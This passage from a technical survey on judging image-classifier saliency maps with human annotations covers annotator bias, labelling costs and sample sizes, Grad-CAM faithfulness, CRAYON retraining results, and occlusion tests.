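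A saliency method could gain the same advantage if people mark regions by adjusting its highlight. For example, Grad-CAM would score better against marks that started from Grad-CAM maps, and a close relative such as HiResCAM might benefit too. The effect may be smaller when people only see a map and then draw from scratch, or when the object has an obvious edge. It may be larger when people mark what they consider relevant, because they have no edge to check the highlight against.

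### Countermeasures

The most effective way to keep marks independent is to have people mark all the pictures before they see any maps. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, maps on the examples were enough to change what people said about a different picture. If people judge each picture's map right after marking it, the map for one duck could therefore influence their mark on the next. Researchers should also save the marks before the judging begins, so that nobody can adjust them.

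Annotators' expectations still influence how they judge a map if they mark the image first. The influence may even be stronger, because people who have just drawn around a duck's head have a definite region to compare the map with and may want to be consistent. Using different people for the two tasks avoids this added influence, though the judges will still have expectations of their own.

Annotators need to know the category in question, but they usually don't need to know whether the model classified the image correctly. In Pafla and colleagues' study, the correctness of the AI's answer affected the perceived quality of an explanation much more than the type of explanation did. Part of this effect may have been justified, because the highlights for wrong answers supported those answers. Even so, hiding the prediction and its probability prevents annotators from giving a map credit for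 a correct classification.

Hiding the method's name prevents people from favouring a method they have heard of, but anyone who has seen a few maps will still recognise LIME by its superpixels. Researchers can make the methods look more alike by showing every map as an outline around the same share of the picture, but this discards differences in saliency within the outline. Hiding the source also doesn't remove anchoring, as the reviewers in Berzak and colleagues' study showed.

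Researchers can use control maps to measure how often people say yes for the wrong reasons. A good control looks like a real map but is unrelated to the picture, such as a map from another photograph or a real map shifted to one side. Uniform noise is a poor control because people can recognise it at a glance. Researchers should check each control against an object mask, since a shifted map can still land on a large object. They can also include maps known to be on the object, made from the object mask without any model.

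Suppose that annotators say yes to a share $y$ of the real maps, a share $f$ of the controls off the object and a share $h$ of the controls on it. If they make mistakes on real maps at the same rates, the share of real maps that are on the object is

$$\frac{y-f}{h-f}$$

If annotators answer yes to 70% of real maps, 20% of controls off the object and 95% of controls on it, the corrected share for real maps is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 67%. This assumes that annotators make errors at the same rates on real maps as on controls, which is optimistic because controls are usually clear cases and many real maps are borderline. Controls also can't show whether a map is faithful, since a fake map made from an object mask should get a yes.

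Varying the display shows which labels depend on it. For each map, researchers can randomly assign half of the annotators to see a heatmap and the other half an outline. If most people say yes to the heatmap and no to the outline, the label reflects the colour scale as much as the map, and researchers should report it as uncertain. Averaging over displays won't remove a tendency that people show with every display, such as accepting spill more readily than gaps.

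### A randomised check

Researchers can measure the influence of maps on their own annotators with a small experiment based on Berzak and colleagues' design. They need a set of pictures and maps from two saliency methods, and they assign each participant at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants see before marking |
|---|---|
| No map | The picture |
| Method 1 | The picture and its map from method 1 |
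| Method 2 | The picture and its map from method 2 |
| Borrowed map | The picture and a map that belongs to another picture |

Everyone gets the same pictures and the same instruction, such as "mark the parts that you would use to recognise the bird". Each participant stays in one group throughout, because maps seen earlier could affect later marks. For each type of map, the main result is

$$\text{pull} = \overline{\text{IoU}}_{\text{seen}} - \overline{\text{IoU}}_{\text{unseen}}$$

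The first term is the average overlap between a map and the marks of people who saw it, and the second is its overlap with the marks of the group without maps. Subtracting the second term corrects for the overlap that a map on the bird would have with people's marks even if it had no influence on them. If participants' average overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 63 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a pull of 0.05.

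A positive pull for the real maps may mean that the maps biased people, or that they helped people notice a relevant part they would otherwise have overlooked. A borrowed map contains no information about the picture, so if it also pulls marks towards itself, at least some of the effect is bias. Judges who have seen none of the maps can then compare the groups' marks, without knowing which group made which, to assess whether the maps made the marks better or worse.

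The researchers should also score both saliency methods against each group's marks. If each method scores higher than the other against the marks of people who saw its own maps, only the marks from the group without maps are suitable for comparing the methods. Agreement between annotators is also worth calculating separately for each group. If people who saw borrowed maps agree with each other more than people who saw none, the maps are increasing agreement without providing any information about the picture.

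## What the labels cost, and how few will do

Control maps, alternative displays and separate groups of annotators all require extra answers, and researchers usually pay for each one. If they want labels for $N$ items from $k$ annotators each, and one answer takes $t$ hours at an hourly wage of $w$, they will pay

$$C = \frac{N\,k\,t\,w}{1-d}$$

where $d$ is the share of paid answers that they later discard, such as practice items. The formula leaves out platform fees and the time it takes to train annotators. It also ignores whether a label can be used again, which can matter more than the price of a single answer.

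### Seconds per answer

Checking a region is much faster than drawing one. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (*We don't need no bounding-boxes*, 2016) had a program propose a box around an object, and five annotators pressed a key to say whether the box was right. An answer took 1.6 seconds on average, or 2.4 seconds when annotators also had to say what kind of mistake the program had made. Drawing a box for ImageNet had taken crowd workers 26 seconds, or 42 with quality control. The quick answers were less reliable, with 14.8% of the yeses and 8.5% of the noes wrong. Borderline boxes took longer (2.2 seconds), and 48% of the wrong answers concerned objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture.

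A saliency map probably takes longer to judge than a bounding box because it has no definite edge. Singla and Feizi paid $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour. Each task therefore took about 45 seconds, in which a worker looked at five images with their heatmaps, gave a confidence rating and wrote a reason.

Drawing time depends on the tool. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), Google's annotators clicked on the outermost points of the object instead of the corners of an imaginary box, and took only 7.4 seconds per box. They had passed a qualifying test, so nobody had to check their boxes. Drawing a box can therefore take 5 to 26 times as long as checking one.

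### When marks become cheaper than ratings

Researchers need new human judgements whenever a new model, saliency method or category leads to a new map, but they can compare a mark made independently of the maps with every later map without paying for more labels.

The payments in the study by Mohseni and colleagues show how quickly this matters. Workers received $0.40 for marking 12 images, of which 10 were usable, so a usable mark cost $0.04. They received $0.20 for rating 14 maps, of which the researchers kept 10, so a usable rating cost $0.02. With ten marks per image and five ratings per map, the costs before platform fees are as follows:

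| Maps per image | Ratings | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| 4 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| 14 (seven methods on two models) | $1.40 | $0.40 |

Marks become cheaper after four maps per image. In general, the break-even number of maps is

$$m^* = \frac{k_{\text{mark}}\,c_{\text{mark}}}{k_{\text{rating}}\,c_{\text{rating}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of annotators and $c$ the price of a usable answer. Mohseni and colleagues collected about 20 ratings per map, not five, so rating a single map cost them as much as ten marks. Their marks for all 1,100 images would have cost about $440.

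This price comparison doesn't measure how useful the labels are. The ratings correlated only moderately with the scores based on marks, so researchers who want to know how people react to a map still have to pay for ratings.

Judgements of one network's maps can also help train another network. Lee and colleagues used CRAYON's judgements, together with the judged maps, to retrain a network of a different design. On Waterbirds, that network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 66.2% to 76.7%. A judged map roughly indicates which part of an image any model should use, but it doesn't show whether the second network's own maps highlight the bird.

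### Expert annotators

Medical outlines cost far more. *Accuracy and practical aspects of semi- and fully automatic segmentation methods* reports that an expert took 30.4 minutes on average to outline the area surgeons had removed from a patient's brain, which cost €17.64 at a postdoctoral researcher's salary. Ten such outlines per patient would cost about €176, so medical studies often use only one or two.

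Experts also change the break-even point. If both tasks require an expert, the wage cancels out and only the number of annotators and the time per answer matter. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers labelled 1,344 chest X-rays in an average of 2.3 hours, or about 6 seconds each. For *CervSpineNet*, two trained annotators and a surgeon needed an average of 72 seconds to trace the bony projections at the back of the neck on an X-ray, and 210 seconds including the conversion to a mask. If one expert does each task, and judging a saliency map takes about as long as labelling a chest X-ray, an outline breaks even only after 12 maps, or 34 with the conversion. The brain outlines would need about 300 maps, although an expert would also take longer to judge a map of a whole brain scan.

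Expert judgements may therefore be cheaper for a single comparison of a few methods. Outlines are better value for a public benchmark that many groups will use. They also save expert time later, since a computer can score new maps against them.

Discarded work is especially expensive when the annotators are physicians. *On the construction of a large-scale database* describes a project in which eight physicians in specialist training began outlining defects in lung scans. Five dropped out because their annotations were unsatisfactory or their schedules didn't allow them to continue. A short trial beforehand would catch some of these problems.

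Experts can save time by correcting a machine's outline, which reduced the brain task to 3.3 minutes and €1.90. But correction can still be slow. For *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a dataset of liver scans, a junior radiologist spent an average of 1.5 hours correcting each machine-made outline, and a senior one spent another half hour reviewing it. Correcting outlines also risks the anchoring that Berzak and colleagues found in grammar labels.

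### How Salient ImageNet stretched its labels

Singla and Feizi reduced the cost per image by labelling units of a network instead of pictures. Five workers judged each of 1,160 pairs of category and unit, which comes to $580 at $0.10 per answer. (The paper's average of 5.66 tasks per worker is too low by a factor of five, because 205 workers would then have given only 1,160 answers instead of 5,800.)

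Workers had based each label on five images. Singla and Feizi then applied it to the 65 of the category's training images that activated the unit most strongly, about 5% of the total. They used the unit's activation map as the mask in each image. This produced 75,400 masks on 52,521 different images, at less than one cent per mask.

The method works only if the unit responds to the same thing in all 65 images. The crowd check mentioned earlier tested this with heatmaps for the five images with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, and 152 of the 160 spurious features passed.

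That is encouraging, but the check compared only images at the two ends of the ranking and skipped the other 55. A unit that responds to both wires and branches could highlight wires at each end and branches in between. The check also left out the 1,000 core features. Workers could see the heatmaps, so they judged whether the red areas looked alike, not whether they would have found the same attribute themselves. If the original label was wrong, a perfect match would only mean that the same mistake applied to 65 images. The link to the original five images is also indirect, because those came from images that the network had assigned to the category, while the 65 came from images whose correct label was that category.

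Singla and colleagues closed some of these gaps in 2022, when they extended each label to 260 images. They checked all 5,000 features, and the images for each included ten chosen at random and the five with the lowest activations. Workers confirmed the same attribute for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The lower figure may reflect the longer list of images or the stricter questions, but it means that extended labels are less reliable for spurious features, which the researchers set out to find. The full dataset also contains unchecked masks for images outside the top 260.

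A more direct check would be to draw a few hundred of the stretched labels at random and ask new workers the original question about each image separately. This would give an error rate for individual images, which neither of the other two checks provides.

### How few labels are enough for retraining

CRAYON shows that retraining a classifier can require surprisingly few judgements. Lee and colleagues repeated their Waterbirds experiment with labels for a random 500 of the 4,795 training images, which is about 1,000 answers instead of 9,590:

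| Labelled images | Accuracy in the worst group | Mean accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 28.35% | 72.08% |
| 500 | 69.69% | 83.64% |
| 4,795 | 72.31% | 85.23% |

The 500 labels produced 94% of the improvement in the worst group's accuracy and 88% of the improvement in mean accuracy. (The sentence reporting the results for 500 images gives the two accuracies in the opposite order, which can't be right because the worst group cannot be more accurate than the average of all the groups.) But CRAYON's other approach, which removes units that respond to irrelevant things, needed labels for most of the units to be fully effective.

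In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar result with independent marks. They trained classifiers to put more of their saliency inside boxes drawn around the objects. Boxes on 1% of the training images were enough to improve the location of the saliency, and boxes on 10% helped about as much as boxes on all of them.

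Cheaper marks, such as boxes instead of outlines, can also be good enough. In *Did You Get What You Paid For?*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on up to 121,356 chest X-rays and compared outlines of abnormalities with boxes generated from those outlines. Networks trained with outlines and boxes recognised abnormalities practically equally well, scoring 95.9 and 95.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Outlines were clearly better for locating abnormalities, with an average overlap score of 0.50 compared with 0.43 for boxes. A box's rough edge therefore seems to matter little if the marks only help to train a classifier, but more if the location itself is the result.

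None of these studies shows how many labels an evaluation needs. A network can learn a general lesson, such as "look at the bird", from a few hundred examples, but the precision of an estimated percentage depends on how many maps people judge.

### Choosing a sample size

Suppose that researchers want to estimate the share of a method's maps that are on the object. They should draw the maps at random and decide in advance how large a margin of error $e$ they can accept. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of maps is

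$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where $p$ is a rough guess at the share, from a pilot study for example. Without a guess, 50% is the safe choice because it gives the largest $n$.

| Margin of error | If about 50% are on the object | If about 80% are on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 maps | 62 maps |
| ±5 points | 385 maps | 246 maps |
| ±3 points | 1,068 maps | 683 maps |

Five ratings for each of 385 maps would cost $38.50 at the price Mohseni and colleagues paid. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

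Salient ImageNet's first round can serve as a worked example. Workers judged 1,000 of the 1,160 features to be part of the main object, a share of 86.2%. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.862 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.862 \times 0.138}{1160}} = 0.862 \pm 0.020$$

or 84.2% to 88.2%. In the second round, which covered the other 768 categories, the share was 87.8%, inside the interval. Some of this is luck, because the first 232 categories were not a random sample. Singla and Feizi had chosen those on which two networks were most or least accurate. The five features of a category may also resemble each other, which would make the true interval wider.

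This simple interval fails when nearly every map passes. If 48 of 50 maps are on the object, it runs from 91% to an impossible 101%. Wilson's interval, which most statistics software offers, gives 87% to 99%.

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to judge more maps than to collect more answers per map. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 answers, 80% of maps are on the object, and annotators are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. With one answer for each of 1,000 maps, about 74% of the answers will be yes. Correcting for mistakes with control maps, as described earlier, brings the estimated share of maps on the object back to 80%, with a margin of about ±3.4 points if the error rates are known. Taking the majority of five answers for each of 200 maps gives an estimate close to 80% without correction, but the margin is ±5.6 points. Several answers per map are worth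 paying for if researchers need a reliable label for each map. Measuring agreement also requires two or more answers for at least some maps.

The answers should also come from many people, because personal habits, such as a tendency to say yes, make one person's answers correlated. If this correlation is $\rho$ and each annotator judges $m$ maps, researchers need about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many maps as they would if each annotator judged only one. With a correlation of only 0.05, 385 maps become 559 if each person judges 10, and 1,136 if each judges 40.

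*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that such habits matter in comparisons between AI models. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, significant results required a larger budget. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another, which covered toxicity. People disagree much less on yes-or-no questions about a bird, so those numbers don't carry over, but they are a reason not to rely on a handful of annotators.

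Rare cases need to be sampled separately. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so a random sample of 500 would contain about six of them. The classifier could still be retrained despite this scarcity, but six maps are too few to estimate reliably how often a method highlights the bird in such images. Researchers who care about this group should have people judge the maps for all 56 images and report the result separately.

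## What a match with human labels shows about the model

With enough labels, researchers can estimate quite precisely how often people say that a method's maps are on the object. They can conclude from these labels that the model uses the object only if the maps are faithful to the model and the labels describe the maps correctly. If either assumption is false, the model may be using something else.

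### How much a yes is worth

Suppose a network relies on either the bird or the water, and both are equally likely at the start. Annotators judge correctly 90% of the time whether a highlight is on the bird. A share $q$ of the maps is faithful. The rest highlight the bird whatever the network uses, as a method that merely picks out conspicuous objects would. Then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{bird}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{water}) = 0.9 - 0.8q$$

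| Share of faithful maps | Yes, if the network relies on the bird | Yes, if it relies on the water | Chance that it relies on the bird, given a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 26% | 78% |
| 40% | 90% | 58% | 61% |
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

A yes from annotators is informative only if they would probably have said no had the network relied on the water. In the last row, annotators approve of nearly every map, so they learn nothing about the network. If 40% of the maps are faithful, even annotators who never make mistakes would raise the last column only from 61% to 62.5%.

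### Maps that highlight what the model did not use

Draelos and Carin identified a specific reason why Grad-CAM can be unfaithful, namely the averaging of gradients that HiResCAM avoids. A grid with only two cells shows the difference:

| | Cell on the bird | Cell on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the grid | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient of the score | 0 | 4 |
| HiResCAM (value × gradient) | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM (value × average gradient, 2) | 8 | 2 |

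If a single fully connected layer turns the grids into scores, each HiResCAM value is exactly what its cell contributes to the score. Here the whole contribution comes from the water, but Grad-CAM gives the bird four times as much saliency.

HiResCAM's guarantee covers only the cells of the last grids. Each cell takes in information from the surrounding picture, so a cell on the bird may be responding to water beside it. Many common networks, including standard ResNets, avoid Grad-CAM's flaw because they average each grid before the final layer. All cells of a grid then have the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map.

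Draelos and Carin ran the crowd comparison described earlier on a network for which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give different maps. When asked which map was more focused on the object, workers chose Grad-CAM's more often in 18 of 20 categories. For sofas, 80% of responses favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM, and for trains the figures were 62% and 16%. Workers chose HiResCAM's map more often only for buses and potted plants. They also tended to find Grad-CAM's highlights bigger in 16 categories and smoother or rounder in all 20. A researcher who let these workers choose the better explanation would have picked Grad-CAM, the method that departs from the network's own calculation. Scoring the maps against object masks would have led to the same choice, since Grad-CAM's average IoU was 0.318 and HiResCAM's was 0.291.

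Grad-CAM can also make a sound model look bad. In two chest scans that Draelos and Carin selected as examples, the Grad-CAM maps made it look as if a network had detected lung problems from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who correctly rejected the Grad-CAM maps would probably have been wrong to reject the network as well.

Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never use overlap with an object mask to judge whether an explanation is correct, but can use it to judge a model once they have proved that the explanation method is faithful. Even then, the choice of overlap measure matters. Draelos and Carin read HiResCAM's low IoUs as a sign that their networks partly used the background. However, IoU is also low when a network uses only a bird's head, and they note that classifiers tend to rely on small, distinctive parts. Saliency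 coverage would have been a better measure.

Some saliency maps omit a region the model relies on. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced predictions back to specific regions of training images and found that networks had learned to rely on small patches that conventional saliency methods failed to expose. An annotator judging a map that omits such a patch can't see from the map that the model relies on it.

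### When people misread the map

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The caption always named the right category for one network and was always a random word for another. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where its accuracy would fall only if it had relied on the caption.

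Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then each did six tasks about one of these two networks. In each task they saw four pictures with their saliency maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. But workers thought that the first relied more on the caption, and they saw no difference for the second, whose captions were random words and so could not help it classify the pictures.

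With 300 answers, the margin of error is about six points, so the true rate could be somewhat above chance, but it would still be far too low for an evaluation. The experiment doesn't show whether the maps were unfaithful or people misread them. It used two methods that score individual pixels, and its task of weighing a picture against its caption is harder than saying whether a highlight is on a cab. More worrying for annotation projects, workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so discarding the unsure answers would not have helped.

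### What a correct label leaves open

People can infer too much from a label even when it is correct and the map is faithful. A map labelled "mainly on the bird" may still have a third of its saliency on the water. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that models mostly relied on relevant concepts, but that a significant share of the explanations combined these with spurious ones, such as water in pictures of ships. "Mainly on the object" therefore doesn't mean that the model would still recognise the object in a different setting.

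A model can also use an irrelevant property of the object's own pixels. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a model uses, but people have to guess what information it takes from them. Dembinsky and colleagues built one set of pictures in which a colour cast over the whole image correlated with the category of clothing. A network could read the colour from the clothing itself. A faithful map would highlight the clothing, and an annotator would correctly agree that it highlights the object, but the network would still fail if the colour changed.

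### Training models to produce plausible maps

If plausible maps were good evidence of what a model relies on, training a model to produce more plausible maps should also improve its behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this in 2026 for explanation-guided learning, in which researchers use marked regions to steer a model's training. Besides the colour cast, they gave networks two shortcuts, a coloured square in the corner and a background that went with the category. They compared two kinds of guidance. One changes the training pictures, for example by showing the clothing without its background. The other penalises saliency outside the clothing or rewards maps that match the clothing's mask.

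Changing the pictures improved the networks' behaviour more than constraining the maps did. The most successful version raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the category. Tests on the clothing alone and the shortcut alone showed that the networks also relied more on the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a background. The maps, however, became only modestly more plausible. Constraining the maps raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

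The gains in plausibility were also largest for gradient-based maps, the type used in training, and smaller for methods such as LIME that alter the picture and observe the result. If the networks had fully switched to the clothing, the other methods should have shown it too. In one case, combining all the guidance made a network more accurate and less reliant on the square, and made its maps more plausible but less faithful. The original maps had been faithful partly because they pointed at the square. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had moved the maps towards the clothing further than it had moved the network.

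They compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The study therefore shows less about ordinary evaluations, in which nobody has trained the model to match the labels. It also measured plausibility by overlap with object masks, not by human judgements, and used artificial pictures.

Akter and colleagues found a similar gap without using any marked regions in training. They trained a network to sort brain scans into three types of tumour, and encouraged its saliency map to change with the picture, for example to flip when the picture was flipped. The highest-scoring pixel lay on the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%, and the share of saliency on the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of three tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences in these tests were small compared with the variation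 between groups of patients, so the results don't show that faithfulness changed, even though an annotator would have preferred the new maps.

The same scans show why a low match is hard to interpret. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but the saliency map's highest-scoring pixel lay on the tumour in less than 13% of scans. The maps may have been wrong, or the networks may have used parts of the scan outside the tumour. Other researchers had already shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from those parts.

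### What CRAYON's success shows

The best argument for human labels is that using them has improved a model. On Waterbirds, the human answers used by CRAYON raised accuracy in the worst group from 28.35% to 72.31%. Lee and colleagues also tested a competing method that used boxes around the birds. It reached 66.36% in the worst group, though its average across the groups was slightly higher (85.85%, against 85.23% for CRAYON). Training for longer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 22.49%. These accuracies don't depend on anyone's opinion of a map, so the answers must have contained useful information.

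The question is what the information was about. Let $s$ be the original map and $s'$ the map of the network during retraining. CRAYON adds one penalty for maps that both participants accepted and another for maps that both rejected:

$$L_{\text{yes}} = \sum_p s'(p)\,\big(1 - s(p)\big), \qquad L_{\text{no}} = \sum_p s'(p)\,s(p)$$

Training on accepted maps keeps the network's saliency where it was, and training on rejected maps pushes it elsewhere. On Waterbirds, the accepted maps alone brought accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background to 67.38%, and the rejected maps alone brought it to 46.57%. An accepted map shows roughly where the bird is, much as a bounding box would, which would explain why the labels also helped a network of a different design. The benefit could therefore come largely from information about the pictures, even if the labels didn't measure what the original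 network relied on.

CRAYON's success partly supports the other premise. Penalising saliency in the wrong place changed how the network behaved, so its Grad-CAM maps must have had some connection to what it used. The network was a standard ResNet, for which Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer doesn't have the averaging flaw. But the connection isn't dependable enough to assume in general. On the face pictures, CRAYON raised the worst group's accuracy from 32.60% to 83.29%, while the boxes barely changed it (33.34%). GradMask, which penalises saliency outside an exact mask, lowered it to 8.43%. Lee and colleagues attribute the boxes' failure to the cheeks and hair inside them.

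Retraining can also work with many wrong labels, as long as the labels push the network toward the right features on average. Evaluating saliency maps requires labels that track what the network relies on in each picture. Waterbirds would be well suited to testing this because its birds are cut-outs, so researchers could put each bird on the opposite background and record whether the original network changes its answer. If it changes mostly on pictures whose maps people rejected, their approval of a map is evidence that the network uses the bird. If it changes equally often on pictures whose maps they accepted, the labels are useful for training but not for evaluating the maps.

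### Plausible maps for people who use them

Faithfulness may not always be the goal, because people have to use these maps, and a map that makes no sense to them may be of little help however accurate it is. The evidence supports measuring plausibility for its own sake in some tasks, but not as a general rule.

In Müller's review, 47 of the 68 user studies compared people who saw saliency maps with people who didn't. Maps improved performance in 55% of these studies, made it worse in 30% and had no effect in 70%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could have several results.) The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for biases in a model. In such cases, as with the wolves in the snow, an accurate map often looks wrong to people, so choosing the method with the more plausible maps would make the maps less useful.

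Plausible maps can also lead people to trust a model too much. Müller cites a study by Maehigashi and colleagues in which well-placed, interpretable maps led people to agree with a model's predictions, right or wrong. In other studies, the quality of the maps made little difference. When Chu, Roy and Andreas asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces, distorted maps worked as well as normal ones. Müller suspects that people didn't need information about location for many of the tasks.

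The case for plausibility is much stronger when people need a location. Correct highlights have long helped people inspect pictures for targets such as defects, and misplaced ones can make them perform worse than no highlights at all. Most of this evidence comes from highlights that were not saliency maps. Still, an inspector looking for a crack needs the highlight to be on the crack, even if the model recognised the part as faulty from something else, and overlap with an expert's mark measures whether it is. Saliency maps have also helped people learn to distinguish similar species, another task in which the highlight has to show something useful about the picture. Beginners' ratings would be a poor guide here, because beginners don't yet know which features matter.

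In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, performance and automatic measures. Their analysis included 166 graduates in information technology, who saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, whose maps mostly trace edges. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three maps for a category, estimated the network's accuracy on that category and predicted which of six further pictures it would classify correctly.

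| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the accuracy estimates (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Share of saliency inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Grad-CAM led to the best accuracy estimates, although it had the least saliency inside the boxes. Guided backpropagation had the most, but Draelos and Carin mention earlier tests showing that it produces convincing maps for networks with random parameters. Grad-CAM may have had an unfair advantage, because participants saw its maps on top of the photograph and the guided backpropagation maps on an empty background.

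Within two of the methods, estimates were better when overlap was higher. When the share of saliency inside the box was 0.1 higher, estimates were closer to the truth by about 1.4 points for Grad-CAM and 1.8 for guided backpropagation, but there was no significant effect for LIME. Kares and colleagues therefore consider overlap one of the more promising substitutes for a user study. But the comparison covers only 12 categories, which may also have differed in other ways. If people assume that a network is accurate when its maps fall on the object, they will do well on categories for which it is accurate, whether or not the maps are faithful. It is safer to measure how well people do the task with the map they will use, including on pictures that the model gets wrong.

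### What each combination permits

The conclusions researchers can draw from a label depend on what they already know about the map and the model. The table assumes that the label is correct. A map counts as "faithful" only if researchers have established its faithfulness without using human opinion. They must likewise test the model's behaviour to establish what it relies on.

| Map | Model | Label: on the object | Label: off the object |
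|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | No firm conclusion about either | The model uses something else or the map is wrong |
| Faithful | Unknown | The model mainly uses the object's pixels in this picture | The model mainly uses something outside the object |
| Unknown | Relies on the object | The map fits the model's behaviour | The map is probably unfaithful |
| Unknown | Relies on the background | The map is probably unfaithful and hides a shortcut | The map fits the model's behaviour |
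| Unknown | Relies on both | The map is incomplete | The map is incomplete |

If researchers have tested both the map and the model and the label still doesn't fit, they should check the threshold and the annotators' understanding of the question before they doubt the tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that written descriptions of a language model's internal activity also need outside evidence, because they can be highly plausible and still untrue. It recommends deriving predictions from the descriptions and checking those predictions by intervening in the model.

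A map that fits the model's behaviour isn't necessarily faithful, because a method that always highlights the object would fit every model that relies on it. Researchers can find out by applying the method to two networks, one known to rely on the object and one known to rely on the background. They show annotators maps for the same pictures without revealing which network each map belongs to, and calculate

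$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{background})$$

A method that highlights the bird regardless of the network has a $d$ of 0, and a perfect method with perfect annotators has a $d$ of 1. Suppose people approve of 95% of method A's maps for the first network and 85% for the second, while the figures for method B are 85% and 30%. Method A has the higher approval rate for both networks, but its $d$ is only 0.10, compared with 0.55 for method B, so method B's maps are far more useful for telling the two networks apart.

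## Covering or disturbing image regions instead of asking people

To compare methods on two networks in this way, researchers must already know what each network relies on, which annotators can't tell them. Researchers can find out with an occlusion test, in which they cover part of a picture and measure how the network's output changes. The test doesn't require anyone to judge a saliency map, but its result depends on which part they cover and what they cover it with.

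### How the test works

Researchers first fix the category, say "waterbird", and record the network's score for the original picture. They keep using that category even if the network later prefers another one. They then choose a region, such as all pixels above a threshold set in advance, and a fill, such as black, grey, the average colour of the dataset or random colours. They also choose a control region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture, because almost any cover lowers the score a little. If $f(x)$ is the score for the original picture, and $x_{\setminus R}$ and $x_{\setminus C}$ are the pictures with the region and the control covered, then

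$$\text{effect} = \big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})\big] - \big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus C})\big]$$

Suppose a network's score is 0.90. It falls to 0.40 when researchers cover the highlighted region and to 0.88 when they cover a background patch of the same size. The drops are 0.50 and 0.02, and the effect is the difference between them, 0.48, so the network evidently used something in the highlighted region. If covering the background had also lowered the score to 0.45, most of the drop would have come from the cover itself. A single background patch may cover something important, so it is safer to average over several random ones.

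These numbers don't show that the highlight is on the bird, because a network that relies on the water could produce the same numbers with a map that highlights the water.

Probabilities can also hide an effect when the network is very confident. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible, although the total probability of the other classes has grown tenfold. The raw score before the softmax shows such changes more clearly.

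### Three versions of the test

Researchers use the same technique for three different purposes:

| What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Cover the highlighted region and run the original network | Whether the network uses something in that region |
| Cover the object and run the original network | Whether the network needs the object |
| Show a second recogniser only the highlighted region | Whether the region is enough to recognise the object |

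The first version tests the map's faithfulness. The second uses an object mask instead of a saliency map, and it separates the two rows of the table about the bird and the water. If the score for "waterbird" stays at 0.85 without the bird, the network doesn't need the bird in that picture.

Only the third comes close to the question that annotators answer. The second recogniser can be a person or another network, but it shouldn't be the original network, which might recognise a "waterbird" from a patch of lake. Even an independent recogniser can succeed without the object. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* that the background of an aeroplane is often the sky, which a machine may use. Recognition also depends on the size of the highlight. If it covers only a few feathers, the bird may be impossible to recognise even though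 the highlight is entirely on it. The bird is easy to recognise when the highlight covers all of it and half the pond, but most of that highlight is off the bird.

The versions can give conflicting results for the same map. Suppose a picture shows two birds and the map highlights one. Covering that bird leaves the score at 0.89, a smaller drop than the background patch caused. The map fails the first version, yet it may be right, because the network responds to either bird and the other one is still visible. The mistake would be clear if covering both birds lowered the score to, say, 0.10, or if showing only the highlighted bird left it at, say, 0.87.

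### Disturbing a region with noise

Salient ImageNet's drake, the example with the bird's head and the water, comes from a gentler test. Singla and Feizi added random noise to a region instead of covering it:

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

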